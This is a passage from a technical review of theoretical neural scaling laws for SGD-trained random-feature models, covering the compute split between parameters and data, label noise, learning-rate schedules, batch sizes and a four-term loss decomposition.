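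This explains a pattern that researchers had seen in real networks. Early in training, the gap between a finite model and an infinitely large one shrinks as 1/M, whatever the data, but after long training it shrinks with an exponent that depends on the task. Bordelon and colleagues reproduced both behaviors in simulations with a = 1.25 and b = 1.5, where the late exponent is 0.5.

Their derivation of the split is less complete than the rest. They calculated the effects of time, data and model size one at a time, with the other two unlimited, and then added up the resulting power laws as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. To test the sum, they trained models with M from 32 to 1,024 on power-law data and took the lowest loss at each level of compute. The resulting frontier followed the predicted power law, and its slope changed with a as expected. This supports using the sum, though the test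 covers only a factor of 32 in model size.

They also tested the prediction on a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, which had to tell animals from objects in a large set of small pictures. From the network's neural tangent kernel at the start of training, they measured a ≈ 2 and b ≈ 1.15. The predicted excess loss then falls as C^(-0.05), and the linearized network matched this well. The exponent is so small that halving the excess loss would take about a million times as much compute.

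### Slow directions delay the others

The argument so far treats each direction as if SGD learned it independently. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) studied how the directions interact in a model trained on a fixed dataset, with random noise added to the updates and a penalty on large weights. The model has the same features as the target, with no random projection.

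They found that each direction follows its own equation, but all the equations share a memory term. How fast a weight changes depends on its past errors as well as its current one, and the strength of this memory depends on how all the directions together respond to a disturbance. Directions that are learned slowly therefore delay those that are learned quickly. Without the memory term, the loss for b = a would fall as the total number of sample visits, counting repeat visits, to the power -(a-1)/a, which is the same exponent as in the training-time term for one pass. With the memory term, the loss falls more slowly.

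The equations of Bordelon and colleagues partly show how much of this carries over to one-pass SGD. When every batch is fresh, the memory from reusing data disappears, but the memory from the random projection remains, so a finite model still has some interaction between directions.

Kramp and colleagues also obtain a two-term loss, but they subtract the size term, a constant times M^(-(a-1)). They say that the formula recovers Bordelon and colleagues' model-size law after long training. That doesn't look right, since the formula would give a negative loss once the training-time term is gone. In Kramp and colleagues' setting, a larger M also gives the target more directions to learn, so the loss increases with M. The subtracted term corrects for the directions that a finite target lacks, and it is accurate only before training reaches the last direction. It therefore gives no reason to change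 the split.

The noise in the updates builds up over time, so the test loss falls to a minimum and then rises again. Kramp and colleagues calculate that the best time to stop training is inversely proportional to the strength of the noise and does not depend on the number of samples or directions. Their simulations with 100 samples and 100 directions roughly agree. The noise in this calculation has a fixed strength, whereas the noise in SGD gradients shrinks as the error shrinks.

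### One large model or several small ones

A developer could also spend the budget on an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. With E models of size M, each trained on N samples, the compute is C = M × N × E. This could help because each model has its own random projection, and averaging cancels some of the errors these projections cause.

Bordelon and colleagues show why splitting a fixed budget across an ensemble of smaller models is usually worse than training one larger model. They divide the loss into a bias, which is the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many projections, and a variance, which is the rest. For an ensemble of E models of size M, the variance is 1/(M × E) times a quantity that may depend on M. At a fixed budget and a fixed N, the factor 1/(M × E) is the same for one model of size 1,000 as for ten models of size 100. The bias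 depends on M but not on E. One larger model is therefore better than an ensemble as long as neither the bias nor the quantity multiplying 1/(M × E) grows with M.

The formulas of Atanasov and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much averaging can help. If the missing share of a direction is f, its contribution to the loss is proportional to f for a single fully trained model and to f² for an infinite ensemble. For a = b = 1.5 and unlimited data, summing over all directions gives an infinite ensemble two-thirds of the excess loss of one of its members. A single model 2.25 times as large as a member would do equally well. For a small ensemble the comparison is as follows, with the excess loss of one model of size M set to 1.

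| Parameters in total | Ensemble of models of size M | One model |
|---|---|---|
| 2M | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 4M | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10M | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Adding models to an ensemble cannot help with directions that all of them miss. Atanasov and colleagues find that an infinite ensemble of random-feature models is equivalent to a single model that can use every direction but has a stronger penalty on its weights. Averaging removes the randomness of the projections, but the penalty remains and suppresses the weak directions.

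### Bounds for finite M and N

Physics-style calculations like the mean-field one are usually reliable, but they are exact only as the system becomes infinitely large. Lin and colleagues gave a proof for finite sizes. For Gaussian inputs and b between 1 and a + 1, they showed that the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of

M^(-(b-1)) + (γN')^(-(b-1)/a)

plus a variance term caused by label noise, which never dominates when b is at most a. The bounds hold for every M and N, with a probability over the random projection that approaches one very quickly as M grows. N' is slightly different from N because of the learning-rate schedule. Lin and colleagues divide training into about log N equal stages, with logarithms to base 2, and halve the learning rate after each stage. Most of the learning happens in the first few stages, so the effective number of samples is N' = N/log N. For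 a million samples this is about 50,000. Their split therefore matches C^(1/(a+1)) and C^(a/(a+1)) only up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a version for b = a with a constant learning rate that averages the weights over the course of training, and there the logarithm disappears.

The proof separates the approximation error, which depends on model size, from the bias, which comes from having a finite number of samples. The lower bound on the approximation error holds because M features can't do better than keeping the M strongest directions. For the upper bound, the proof picks a cutoff k of at most M/3 and adds two errors. The first comes from the directions beyond k, which the model may miss, and is about M^(-(b-1)) when k is close to M/3. The second arises because the weak directions leak into the features and disturb the weights of the strong ones. It is about M^(-a) times the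 sum of the squared weights up to k. The squared weight of direction i is i^(a-b), so if b is below a + 1, the sum grows as M^(a+1-b) and the second error is also about M^(-(b-1)). If b is above a + 1, the upper and lower bounds no longer match.

The upper bound on the bias has the same structure, with the cut-off at about (γN')^(1/a) instead of M. The lower bound applies when this cut-off is below a constant fraction of M. With training beyond that point, the bias can be smaller, but the model-size term then dominates.

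The sum of two terms is at most twice the larger one, so bounds that hold only up to constant factors cannot distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues ran simulations to check whether the additive formula describes the actual curve. They trained models of many sizes on different numbers of samples with b = a, averaged the loss over 1,000 random targets and projections, and fitted a constant plus two power laws to the results, using the same fitting method as Hoffmann and colleagues.

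| Spectral exponent a | Input numbers | Exponent of M, fitted | Exponent of M, predicted | Exponent of N', fitted | Exponent of N', predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The fitted exponents for M are about 7 or 8% too high, and those for N' are closer to the theory. With these exponents, the formula for the best split has M growing as C^0.39 for a = 1.5 and C^0.31 for a = 2. The theory gives C^0.40 and C^0.33, so the errors would hardly matter to a developer.

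The recommended ratio of samples to parameters grows as M^(a-1). With a = 1.5, and leaving out constants, a model with a million parameters needs a billion samples, and a model with a billion parameters needs about 30 trillion. Lin and colleagues describe the result as advice to use a number of samples "slightly larger" than the number of parameters, but "slightly" is fair only when a is very close to 1.

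The simulated targets also included label noise with a variance of 1, which is large compared with the measured excess loss. A constant and two power laws still fit the results.

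## How label noise and the learning rate change the split

It is surprising that a constant and two power laws fit noisy data so well, because the usual statistical analysis divides the excess loss into three parts. Besides the model-size and training-time terms, there is the variance, which is the extra loss from fitting randomness in the particular samples the model saw. Variance normally grows with model size, because more parameters can fit more noise. Lin and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the fitted scaling laws. With a variance term, enlarging the model at a fixed N must eventually increase the loss, but in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the loss always falls as M grows.

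### How much noise reaches the weights

Suppose every target contains random noise with mean zero and variance σ². An SGD step treats this noise as model error, so it adds a random change of variance γ²σ²λ_i to the weight in direction i, where γ is the learning rate. Each later step shrinks this change, multiplying it by 1 - γλ_i.

Each training step adds noise from the labels and shrinks the noise already there. In a direction that training has already learned, these two effects balance, and the remaining noise adds about γλ_iσ²/2 to the loss. This amount falls with the learning rate γ under Lin and colleagues' schedule, which halves the rate every N' = N/log N steps. It stops falling when the rate reaches about 1/(λ_i N'), because the N' steps between halvings are then too few to shrink the old noise much. At that point the direction adds about σ²/(2N'), which doesn't depend on λ_i, so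 every learned direction adds roughly the same amount.

In directions that training has not learned, the kicks pile up without shrinking. Direction i then adds (γN'λ_i)²σ²/N', which is less than σ²/N' and falls quickly as i grows. All of these directions together add only a fixed fraction of what the learned ones do. The variance is therefore about σ²/N' times the number of learned directions:

variance ≈ σ² min(M, (γN')^(1/a)) / N'.

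Lin and colleagues prove that this is right up to constant factors. The formulas below leave out the logarithm in N'.

The variance of one-pass SGD stops growing once the model has more parameters than there are directions that SGD can learn from the samples. With a = 1.5, a million samples and 100,000 parameters, an exact least-squares fit would have a variance of about 0.11σ², and adding parameters would increase it. One-pass SGD learns only about 10,000 directions, so its variance is about 0.01σ², and making the model ten times larger doesn't change it. Stopping after one pass has a similar effect to a penalty on large weights, which is why statisticians call it implicit regularization.

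### Why the fitted laws show no variance

Let k = N^(1/a) be the number of directions a model can learn from N samples at a learning rate of order 1. The variance is then at most about k/N = k^(-(a-1)), and the training-time term is k^(-(b-1)), which is larger if b is below a. For example, with a = 2, b = 1.5, σ² = 1 and a million samples, the training-time term is 0.032 and the variance is 0.001, ignoring constants. If M is smaller than k, the variance is M/N, which is less than the model-size term by the same argument.

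When b = a and M is at least N^(1/a), the variance has the same exponent as the training-time term by Lin and colleagues' own formulas, although they describe it as strictly smaller in order than the other terms. A fit cannot separate the two terms, because they have the same shape and the variance only raises the constant in front. This probably explains the results of their simulations, all of which used b = a. Label noise does not change the exponents of the split as long as b is at most a and the learning rate decays.

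Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow simple scaling laws for the same reason, since training makes so few passes over the data that variance stays small. They cite experiments with up to seven passes over the same text, in which the simple formula failed and researchers needed a more complicated one. This fits the conjecture but only weakly supports it, because a model learns less from a repeated sample than from a new one even when the targets contain no noise.

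### When b is above a

If b is larger than a, the signal decays faster than the spectrum and the variance is no longer negligible next to the bias. The table shows both terms for a = 2, b = 2.5 and a million samples, with M large, σ² = 1 and constants left out.

| Initial learning rate | Directions learned | Training-time term | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00100 | 0.00103 |
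| 0.063 | 251 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.00100 | 0.00010 | 0.00110 |

At the highest rate, training learns 1,000 directions, but most of them contain so little signal that learning them does more harm than good. Learning direction k removes about k^(-b) from the loss and adds about σ²/N in variance. It is worth doing only up to the point where these are equal, which is k = N^(1/b). Training reaches (γN)^(1/a) directions, so the rate that stops at the right place is

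γ ~ N^(a/b - 1).

With this rate, the excess loss for a large model falls as N^(-(b-1)/b). The model needs only as many parameters as there are directions worth learning, so M ~ N^(1/b), or N ~ M^b. Putting this into C = MN gives

M ~ C^(1/(b+1)), N ~ C^(b/(b+1)), excess loss ~ C^(-(b-1)/(b+1)).

In the basic split, the exponents depended only on a, but here they depend only on b. Reaching direction k takes about k^a samples, and averaging out the noise in it takes about k^b. Each direction needs the larger of these two numbers, so both cases follow the rule N ~ M^max(a,b).

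The smaller learning rate is essential only when the model is too large. Lin and colleagues' bounds show that when M is at or below N^(1/b), any initial rate between M^a/N and a constant gives the same loss up to constant factors, because the small model limits how many directions can pick up noise. A developer who chooses the right split can therefore use any initial rate in this range, provided that the rate decays afterwards. Noise changes the best split even if the initial rate stays the same.

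Lin and colleagues' result stops at b = a + 1, where their bounds cease to match, and they left the gap to future work. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) have the same limit when the features are random mixtures. Li and colleagues cover every b above 1 when the targets are noisy, but only for a model that uses the M strongest directions unmixed. They warn that the two kinds of model may behave differently beyond b = a + 1.

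### The cost of a constant learning rate

The variance formula above depends on the learning rate falling during training. If it stays constant, the noise in direction i never drops below γλ_iσ²/2. Adding this up over all directions gives a multiple of γσ², however many samples there are:

excess loss ≈ M^(-(b-1)) + (γN)^(-(b-1)/a) + γσ².

The best constant learning rate balances the last two terms. Bordelon and Mori find that this rate shrinks as N^(-(b-1)/(a+b-1)), and that the excess loss of a large model shrinks equally fast. For any a and b, the loss shrinks more slowly than it does with a decaying learning rate. For the example in the table, the best constant rate is about 0.003 and the excess loss is about 0.005, ten times the best value in the table.

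Decaying the learning rate as a power of the step number, t^(-δ), gives no better exponent than a well-chosen constant rate. The decaying rate falls by only a fixed factor over the second half of training, so the noise from the last updates has too little time to fade.

Bordelon and Mori used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for finding the best path over time, to derive the schedule that minimises the final loss. A kick at step t shrinks by an amount that depends on the sum of all later learning rates. Under the best schedule, every step ends up contributing the same amount to the final variance. When b is above a, this gives

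γ_t ~ N^(a/b - 1) (1 - t/N)^(2a-1),

which starts at the same rate that Lin and colleagues found and falls smoothly to zero. With a = 2 it is a cubic decay.

When b is below a, the same calculation gives a starting rate that grows with N, which would make training unstable. The best schedule instead holds the rate at the highest stable value for most of training and lowers it at the end. The share of training spent on the final decay shrinks as N^(-(a-b)/(2a-1)). For a = 2 and b = 1.5, that is about 10% at a million samples and 3% at a billion, ignoring constants.

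With the best schedule, the excess loss of a large model falls as N^(-(b-1)/max(a,b)). Bordelon and Mori checked this on simulated data with b = 3.5, a model size of 500 and noisy targets:

| Spectral exponent a | Exponent of N, best constant rate | Exponent of N, best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The exponents fitted to the simulations matched these predicted values. Having a decay matters much more than its exact shape. With the right starting rate, any schedule that approaches zero faster than (1 - t/N)^(a-1) gives the same exponent. A straight-line decay meets this condition if a is below 2, and the cosine-shaped decay common in practice does if a is below 3.

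All of these schedules require the developer to know N in advance. This is a mild requirement in the budget problem, because choosing M fixes N.

Li and colleagues derive the same exponents from a formula for the whole loss curve. They measure training progress by the sum of the learning rates so far instead of the number of steps. Measured this way, the training-time term is the same for every schedule, and the schedule affects only how much noise enters and how much of it fades. They compare a constant rate with exponential decay over the whole run and with "warmup-stable-decay", which holds the rate constant for most of the run and decays it only near the end. Exponential decay from the start is worse by a logarithmic factor because the rate is low for so much of the run. When b is below a, warmup-stable-decay removes that factor. Developers of language models have adopted this schedule,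 typically with 10 to 20% of training in the decay phase.

### A worked example

The best split comes from balancing each training-time law against the model-size term M^(-(b-1)). Bordelon and Mori do this in an appendix for the best schedule and get M ~ C^(1/(max(a,b)+1)), in agreement with Lin and colleagues. Their simulated loss curves at different model sizes follow the predicted slopes both for a = 1.5 with b = 2 and for a = 2 with b = 1.5. For a constant learning rate retuned for each budget, Li and colleagues' calculation gives M ~ C^(1/(a+b)).

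The table applies these formulas to a = 2 and b = 2.5, with a budget that grows 1,000-fold.

| Training | M grows as | Growth in M | Growth in N | Excess loss falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact targets | C^0.33 | 10 | 100 | 32 |
| Label noise, good schedule | C^0.29 | 7.2 | 139 | 19 |
| Label noise, best constant rate | C^0.22 | 4.6 | 215 | 10 |

Noise shifts the split towards data in both cases, but much more with a constant rate. The constant rate also has to fall tenfold over this range. With a constant rate, noise also affects targets with b below a. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, M still grows as C^0.33 with noise under a good schedule, but only as C^0.29 under a constant rate.

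The apparent contradiction between these results and those of Paquette and colleagues comes from the learning rate. Paquette and colleagues trained with exact targets, but they remark in a footnote that label noise would leave their exponents unchanged up to the scale at which the noise becomes the limiting factor, after which more compute brings no benefit. They keep the same learning rate at every budget, so the γσ² term in the formula above is a fixed floor. While the other two terms are far above this floor, the noise hardly matters and M grows as C^0.33 in the example. Once those terms fall to the floor, the loss stops improving.

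With a = 2 and b = 2.5, the excess loss at the best split without noise falls as C^(-1/2). If the learning rate is 0.1 and the noise variance is 0.01, the noise floor is 0.001, and the loss reaches it at a budget of about a million, ignoring constants. If the noise variance were ten times smaller, the loss would reach the floor at a budget of about 100 million. The exponent 0.22 applies when a developer keeps lowering the constant rate to reduce the floor, and 0.29 applies when a developer uses a decaying schedule.

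### Larger batches

Averaging the gradient over B samples divides the variance of the gradient noise in each step by B, but it also reduces the number of steps by a factor of B. In the constant-rate formula of Li and colleagues, only the ratio γ/B matters for a given N. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate therefore leaves the formula's prediction unchanged, until the rate reaches the stability limit.

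A developer can therefore enlarge the batches during training instead of lowering the learning rate. Bordelon and Mori show that holding the rate at its maximum and enlarging the batches reaches the same loss with the same number of samples. When b is above a, training this way takes about N^(a/b) steps. With a = 2 and b = 2.5, a billion samples would need about 16 million steps, ignoring constants. The steps are larger, but computers can process a batch in parallel, so training finishes sooner. The compute budget C = MN depends on the number of samples, not the number of steps, so the best split stays the same.

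Chen and colleagues study training with a decaying learning rate and a fixed number of steps. They prove that, for b below a + 1, moving samples from one batch to another changes only the variance, not the model-size or training-time terms. The best batch size at each step is proportional to the square root of that step's influence, the share of its noise that survives to the end of training.

They tested this with a = 2, b = 1.5, 64 parameters, 64 steps and 512 samples. Compared with equal batches of eight, their rule cut the variance by 32%, close to the predicted 31%, while small batches early and large ones late raised it by 50%. The learning rate in these runs fell 64-fold by the last step, so late steps barely moved the weights and large batches there wasted samples. Late noise is a problem only if the learning rate stays high, so this result only appears to contradict Bordelon and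 Mori's advice.

The practical gain is probably small in this example, because b is below a and the variance does not limit the loss as training grows. To use the rule, a developer would also have to estimate the spectrum of the features.

### Signs of both cases in neural networks

Whether b is above or below a affects the split, and tuning the learning rate is an indirect way to find out. As training gets longer, the best initial rate of a decaying schedule should stay the same if b is below a and fall if b is above a.

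Bordelon and Mori looked for this in two kinds of network. One was a ResNet, which they trained with SGD on a dataset of small images that was large enough for a single pass. When they kept the learning rate constant during training, the best rate was lower for longer runs. With a decaying schedule, the best rate was roughly the same for all run lengths, and the loss was lower than with a constant rate at every length. These results match the theory for b < a. An earlier measurement from the tangent kernel of a similar network gave a ≈ 2 and b ≈ 1.15, which also fits this case.

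In their other test, they trained GPT-2-style language models, with 125 million parameters outside the embedding layer, on web text. The best initial learning rate fell with training length even under a cosine decay, as the theory predicts for b above a. This is much weaker evidence, because the theory covers only plain SGD in a model with fixed features, and they trained the language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update of each parameter. They also did not measure a or b, and the falling rate could have other causes.

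Li and colleagues tested their loss-curve formula more directly on language models. They trained Llama-type models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each, using three learning-rate schedules. They fitted the formula to the loss curve from one schedule, which cuts the rate at 80% and again at 90% of training, and it accurately predicted the curves for the other two. They also used the fitted formula to compute the best schedule for a 1-billion-parameter model of a different design. This schedule held the rate steady and then decayed it far below the usual tenth of its peak, and it gave a lower final loss than all three standard schedules.

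This is good evidence that noise enters and fades in language models roughly as the linear model describes. It provides little evidence about the split, because the formula's parameters came from the fit and the experiments did not search for the best model size at each budget.

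## Two further terms in the loss: the cross term and gradient noise

SGD is noisy even when every target is exact. Each step uses a single sample, which pushes the weights partly in wrong directions while the model's predictions are still wrong. The random projection adds another error that depends on M and N together. For some values of a and b, these two errors outweigh the model-size and training-time terms, and the additive formula gives the wrong split. Paquette and colleagues found both errors by calculating the whole loss curve of one-pass SGD with exact targets and a constant learning rate.

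### How past errors feed back into the loss

The M features are correlated, but rotating them gives M uncorrelated directions, each with its own eigenvalue λ. On average, one SGD step multiplies the squared weight error in each direction by 1 - 2γλ + 2γ²λ² and adds γ²λ times the current loss. Label noise adds to the weight error in the same way, because the size of an SGD step depends on the prediction error, whatever causes it.

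Adding up all directions gives an equation for the expected loss L after N steps:

L(N) = F(N) + K(N-1) L(0) + K(N-2) L(1) + ... + K(0) L(N-1).

Mathematicians call this a Volterra equation, meaning that the present value of an unknown function depends on a weighted sum of its own past values. F(N) is the gradient-descent part, the loss that would remain if the steps had no randomness. The weights K form the noise kernel. K(s) is the loss that remains, s steps later, from the random kick that one unit of loss causes:

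K(s) = γ² × the sum over all directions of λ² (1 - 2γλ + 2γ²λ²)^s.

One factor of λ appears because gradient noise is larger in directions with more variance, and the other because an error in such a direction adds more to the loss.

With a = 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the values of K add up to about 0.14. One unit of loss therefore causes 0.14 further units over the rest of training, those cause about 0.02 more, and so on. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) writes the solution as this kind of series. The series converges only if the values of K add up to less than 1. Otherwise training diverges. For a = 1.5, the sum reaches 1 at a learning rate of about 0.52.

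### Why the learning rate must fall with M when a is below 1

For a small learning rate γ, the values of K add up to about γ/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues. As the number of directions grows, that sum stays finite only if a is above 1. For a below 1, Paquette and colleagues keep the number of directions proportional to M, so the sum grows as M^(1-a) and the learning rate has to shrink as M^(-(1-a)). For a = 0.8, the upper limit on the learning rate is about 0.073 with 10,000 directions and 0.027 with a million.

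The smaller learning rate slows learning. SGD needs about i^a / γ samples to learn direction i, so for any a below 1 it needs about M^a × M^(1-a) = M samples to reach direction M. With a above 1, it needs about M^a. If a is below 1/2, even the sum of the squared eigenvalues grows without limit as M grows. The noise kernel then stops being a power law, and the proofs no longer apply.

### Replacing the random projection

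F and K still depend on the random projection, through the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the features. Paquette and colleagues remove this randomness with a deterministic equivalent. In random matrix theory, this is a fixed matrix that can replace a large random one in certain calculations, because the results are nearly the same for almost every random draw.

The random matrix here is the resolvent (A - z)^(-1). A is the covariance matrix of the features, written in terms of the input directions, and z is a number. Both F and K are integrals of the resolvent over z, so replacing the resolvent also replaces them. The deterministic equivalent is a diagonal matrix, and its entry for direction i is

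1 / (λ_i m(z) - z), with m(z) = 1 / (1 + (1/M) × the sum over i of λ_i / (λ_i m(z) - z)),

where λ_i = i^(-a). Each direction now stands alone, except that the factor m(z), which is the same for all of them, rescales its eigenvalue. As z approaches zero, which corresponds to unlimited training, this reproduces the earlier rule for a fully trained model, with a missing share of 1/(1 + rλ_i).

### What is proved

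For Gaussian inputs, the Volterra equation gives the exact loss averaged over the samples, for a given projection. When a is above 1, the loss of a single run keeps fluctuating around this average however large the model is.

Nobody has proved that the deterministic equivalent is accurate enough for this problem. Paquette and colleagues conjecture that the ratio between the true expected loss and their deterministic curve approaches 1 at every step as M grows. They say a proof would need a custom analysis because the calculation requires such high precision. Their evidence is that the predicted curves match SGD runs for M from 200 to 12,800. *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to training with momentum. It also proves its results only for the deterministic equivalent, and reports excellent numerical agreement.

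The series of repeated feedback is hard to sum, but if the learning rate is at most half the stability limit, the series is at most a constant times its first feedback term. In that term, recent errors add a multiple of F(N), and the large errors at the start of training add a multiple of K(N)/γ. The loss is therefore F(N) + K(N)/γ up to constant factors, and Paquette and colleagues derive power laws for both. Their theorem assumes that a is above 1/2 and b is below 3a + 2, and it excludes the exact boundaries between regimes.

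Some terms depend on the conjecture more than others. For b below a + 1, Lin and colleagues derived the model-size and training-time terms without any deterministic equivalent. They also proved that the eigenvalues of the features follow i^(-a) up to constant factors. This is enough to determine the exponent of the noise kernel, which depends only on those eigenvalues. The cross term is less certain because it depends on how the target lines up with the eigenvectors.

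*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) extends the eigenvalue result to some nonlinear features. It proves that if a polynomial function acts on each random feature, the eigenvalues keep the exponent a, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem does not cover the loss. The logarithmic factors can still be visible at realistic sizes. For a = 1.31 and a squared or cubed feature, a straight-line fit to eigenvalues 11 to 200 gives an exponent between 1.06 and 1.17.

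### The four terms

For a above 1, the excess loss is, up to constant factors,

N^(-(b-1)/a) + M^(-min(b-1, a)) + M^(-1) N^(-(1-1/a)) + N^(-(2-1/a)).

The cross term, M^(-1) N^(-(1-1/a)), appears only when b is above a + 1. The table lists the cause of each term.

| Term | Formula | Cause | Name in Ferbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time | N^(-(b-1)/a) | Parts of the target that SGD has not learned yet | Population bias |
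| Model-size | M^(-min(b-1, a)) | Parts of the target that the features cannot represent | Model capacity |
| Cross | M^(-1) N^(-(1-1/a)) | Wrong weights that the projection creates and SGD has not corrected yet | Embedding bias |
| Gradient noise | N^(-(2-1/a)) | Random kicks from early steps that have not faded yet | Variance |

Three of these terms come from the same calculation. After N samples, SGD has learned about the first k = N^(1/a) directions, and the error in the later directions remains. In direction i, the unlearned target contributes i^(-b), the wrong weights contribute i^(-a)/M, and gradient noise contributes i^(-2a). Summing each contribution from direction k onwards gives the training-time term k^(-(b-1)), the cross term k^(-(a-1))/M and the gradient-noise term k^(-(2a-1)).

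### What causes the cross term

Suppose the target is simply x_1. SGD builds up a weight on x_1 by giving feature j a parameter proportional to S_j1, the amount of x_1 that it contains. But each feature also contains every other input. With parameters equal to S_j1, the model gives input x_i the weight

S_11 S_1i + S_21 S_2i + ... + S_M1 S_Mi.

This should be zero, but it is a sum of M random products and is typically about 1/√M. For M = 1,000, learning x_1 puts a wrong weight of about 0.03 on each of the other inputs.

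These wrong weights add λ_i/M to the loss in direction i. SGD can correct them, but only as fast as it learns anything else in that direction, so corrections in weak directions take a long time. The term depends on both M and N because a larger M makes the wrong weights smaller and a larger N lets SGD correct more of them. Paquette and colleagues describe this as a distortion of the features.

Each direction in the target creates wrong weights in proportion to its squared weight w_i², so the cross term is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is the squared kernel norm. If b is above a + 1, this sum is finite and the cross term has the form given above. If b is below a + 1, the sum over the first k directions grows as k^(a+1-b). The leftover wrong weights then add about k/M times the training-time term, which is negligible until the model has learned nearly as many directions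 as it has features.

When b is above a + 1, the cross term eventually dominates. Ignoring constants, it overtakes the training-time term at about N = M^(a/(b-a)) when b is between a + 1 and 2a, and the gradient noise at about N = M when b is above 2a.

There is good evidence that the projection causes this term, rather than SGD. In *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) study ridge regression, which solves for the parameters directly with a penalty on large ones. This method doesn't use SGD, but the loss still contains M^(-1) N^(-(1-1/a)) when the penalty is fixed. The gradient-noise term is absent, as expected without SGD.

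### What causes the gradient noise

The model's error is large at the start of training, so its early steps are large and add noise to the weights in every direction. This noise soon fades in strong directions, but in weak directions it fades about as slowly as an unlearned part of the target would. After N samples, the noise in directions beyond N^(1/a) remains.

In direction i, gradient noise contributes i^(-2a) and the target contributes i^(-b), so the noise outweighs the unlearned target if b is above 2a. Much of training then goes to removing errors that SGD itself introduced. If b is below 2a, the unlearned target always outweighs the noise.

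Unlike label noise, this noise doesn't put a floor under the loss at a constant learning rate, because it shrinks as the model improves. When a is above 1, lowering the constant learning rate γ makes the term larger, because the term is proportional to γ^(-(1-1/a)). With a = 2, a learning rate ten times lower makes it about three times larger. Each update adds less noise, but the noise fades so much more slowly that more of it remains at the end. When a is below 1, the exponent changes sign and a lower learning rate can help.

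The next table shows all four terms for a = 2, b = 5, M = 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, using the constants that Paquette and colleagues derive. The losses are in millionths. The theory determines the gradient noise only up to a constant factor, so that column is only a rough guide.

| Samples N | Training-time | Gradient noise | Cross | Model-size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,250 | 495 | 24 | 0.03 | 1,769 |
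| 1,000 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 0.03 | 35.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Gradient noise only overtakes the training-time term at around a thousand samples, even though b is well above 2a. Paquette and colleagues warn that small simulations may therefore miss it. The cross term then dominates, and it would take tens of millions of samples before the model-size term became as large.

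### Where two terms are enough

At 100,000 samples, the training-time and model-size terms in the table add up to 0.03, but the total loss is 0.80. Someone using the two-term formula would conclude that this model was fully trained and more data would not help, although the loss could still fall 26-fold.

With a above 1, the two-term formula is correct up to constant factors only if b is below a + 1, a range Paquette and colleagues call Phase Ia. The cross term is negligible there for the reason given above. Gradient noise is negligible too, because it matters only when b is above 2a, which is larger than a + 1. *A Dynamical Model* and Lin and colleagues both derived the best split from the training-time and model-size terms, and Paquette and colleagues point out that the two results agree with the four-term law only in this phase. Lin and colleagues' theorem covers only b below a + 1, so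 the disagreement outside that range is not an error in the theorem.

This phase may also matter most in practice. The image task measured earlier is far inside it. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues suggest that SGD noise has had little effect in experiments with one-pass training of neural networks because real tasks are in this phase.

### Two exponents for the model-size term

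Bordelon and colleagues obtain the same four terms from a mean-field calculation, except that their model-size term is M^(-min(b-1, 2a)), while Paquette and colleagues give M^(-min(b-1, a)). The two formulas differ when b > a + 1.

The exponent a is the right one for a single model. As in the comparison with ensembles, a missing share f of direction i adds f × i^(-b) to a single model's loss, while the f² in Bordelon and colleagues' formula gives the loss of an infinite ensemble. The share is not squared for a single model because a fully trained model projects the target onto the space its features span, so by Pythagoras' theorem its loss is the squared length of the target minus that of the captured part.

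For the target x_1, with a = 2 and 1,000 features, the loss of a fully trained model is the missing share of direction 1, about 2.5 × 10^(-6). The square of that share is only 6 × 10^(-12). Adding up the loss from the wrong weights agrees with the unsquared share, because SGD can never correct the weights beyond about direction M. The loss from these weights adds up to M^(-a), which is one millionth here, ignoring constants. The ridge regression result also contains M^(-a), and Atanasov and colleagues also find a regime in which the variance from the random features limits performance.

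None of this changes the best split when a is above 1. The two exponents are equal for b up to a + 1. For larger b, the cross term prevents the model-size term from mattering. With N = C/M, the cross term becomes

C^(-(1-1/a)) M^(-1/a),

which falls as M grows. While the cross term dominates, a developer should therefore move compute from samples to parameters, until the training-time term or the gradient noise becomes as large. This happens well before N reaches M^a, and until then the cross term is larger than M^(-a). The model-size term is too small to affect the choice at that point, and replacing it with an even smaller one makes no difference.

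The exponent does matter when a model is trained on far more samples than the best split gives it, for instance because a small model is cheaper to run. If b is above a + 1, the loss of such a model levels off at about M^(-a), so a developer who assumed M^(-2a) would expect a much lower loss than any amount of training could reach.

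## The best split in each regime of data and target

With four terms in the loss instead of two, the best split still comes from balancing two terms against each other. The values of a and b determine which two. If a budget C pays for M parameters and N = C/M samples, each term becomes a power of C times a power of M. For a above 1, they are:

| Term | Size at a fixed budget | As M grows |
|---|---|---|
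| Training-time | C^(-(b-1)/a) M^((b-1)/a) | rises |
| Gradient noise | C^(-(2-1/a)) M^(2-1/a) | rises |
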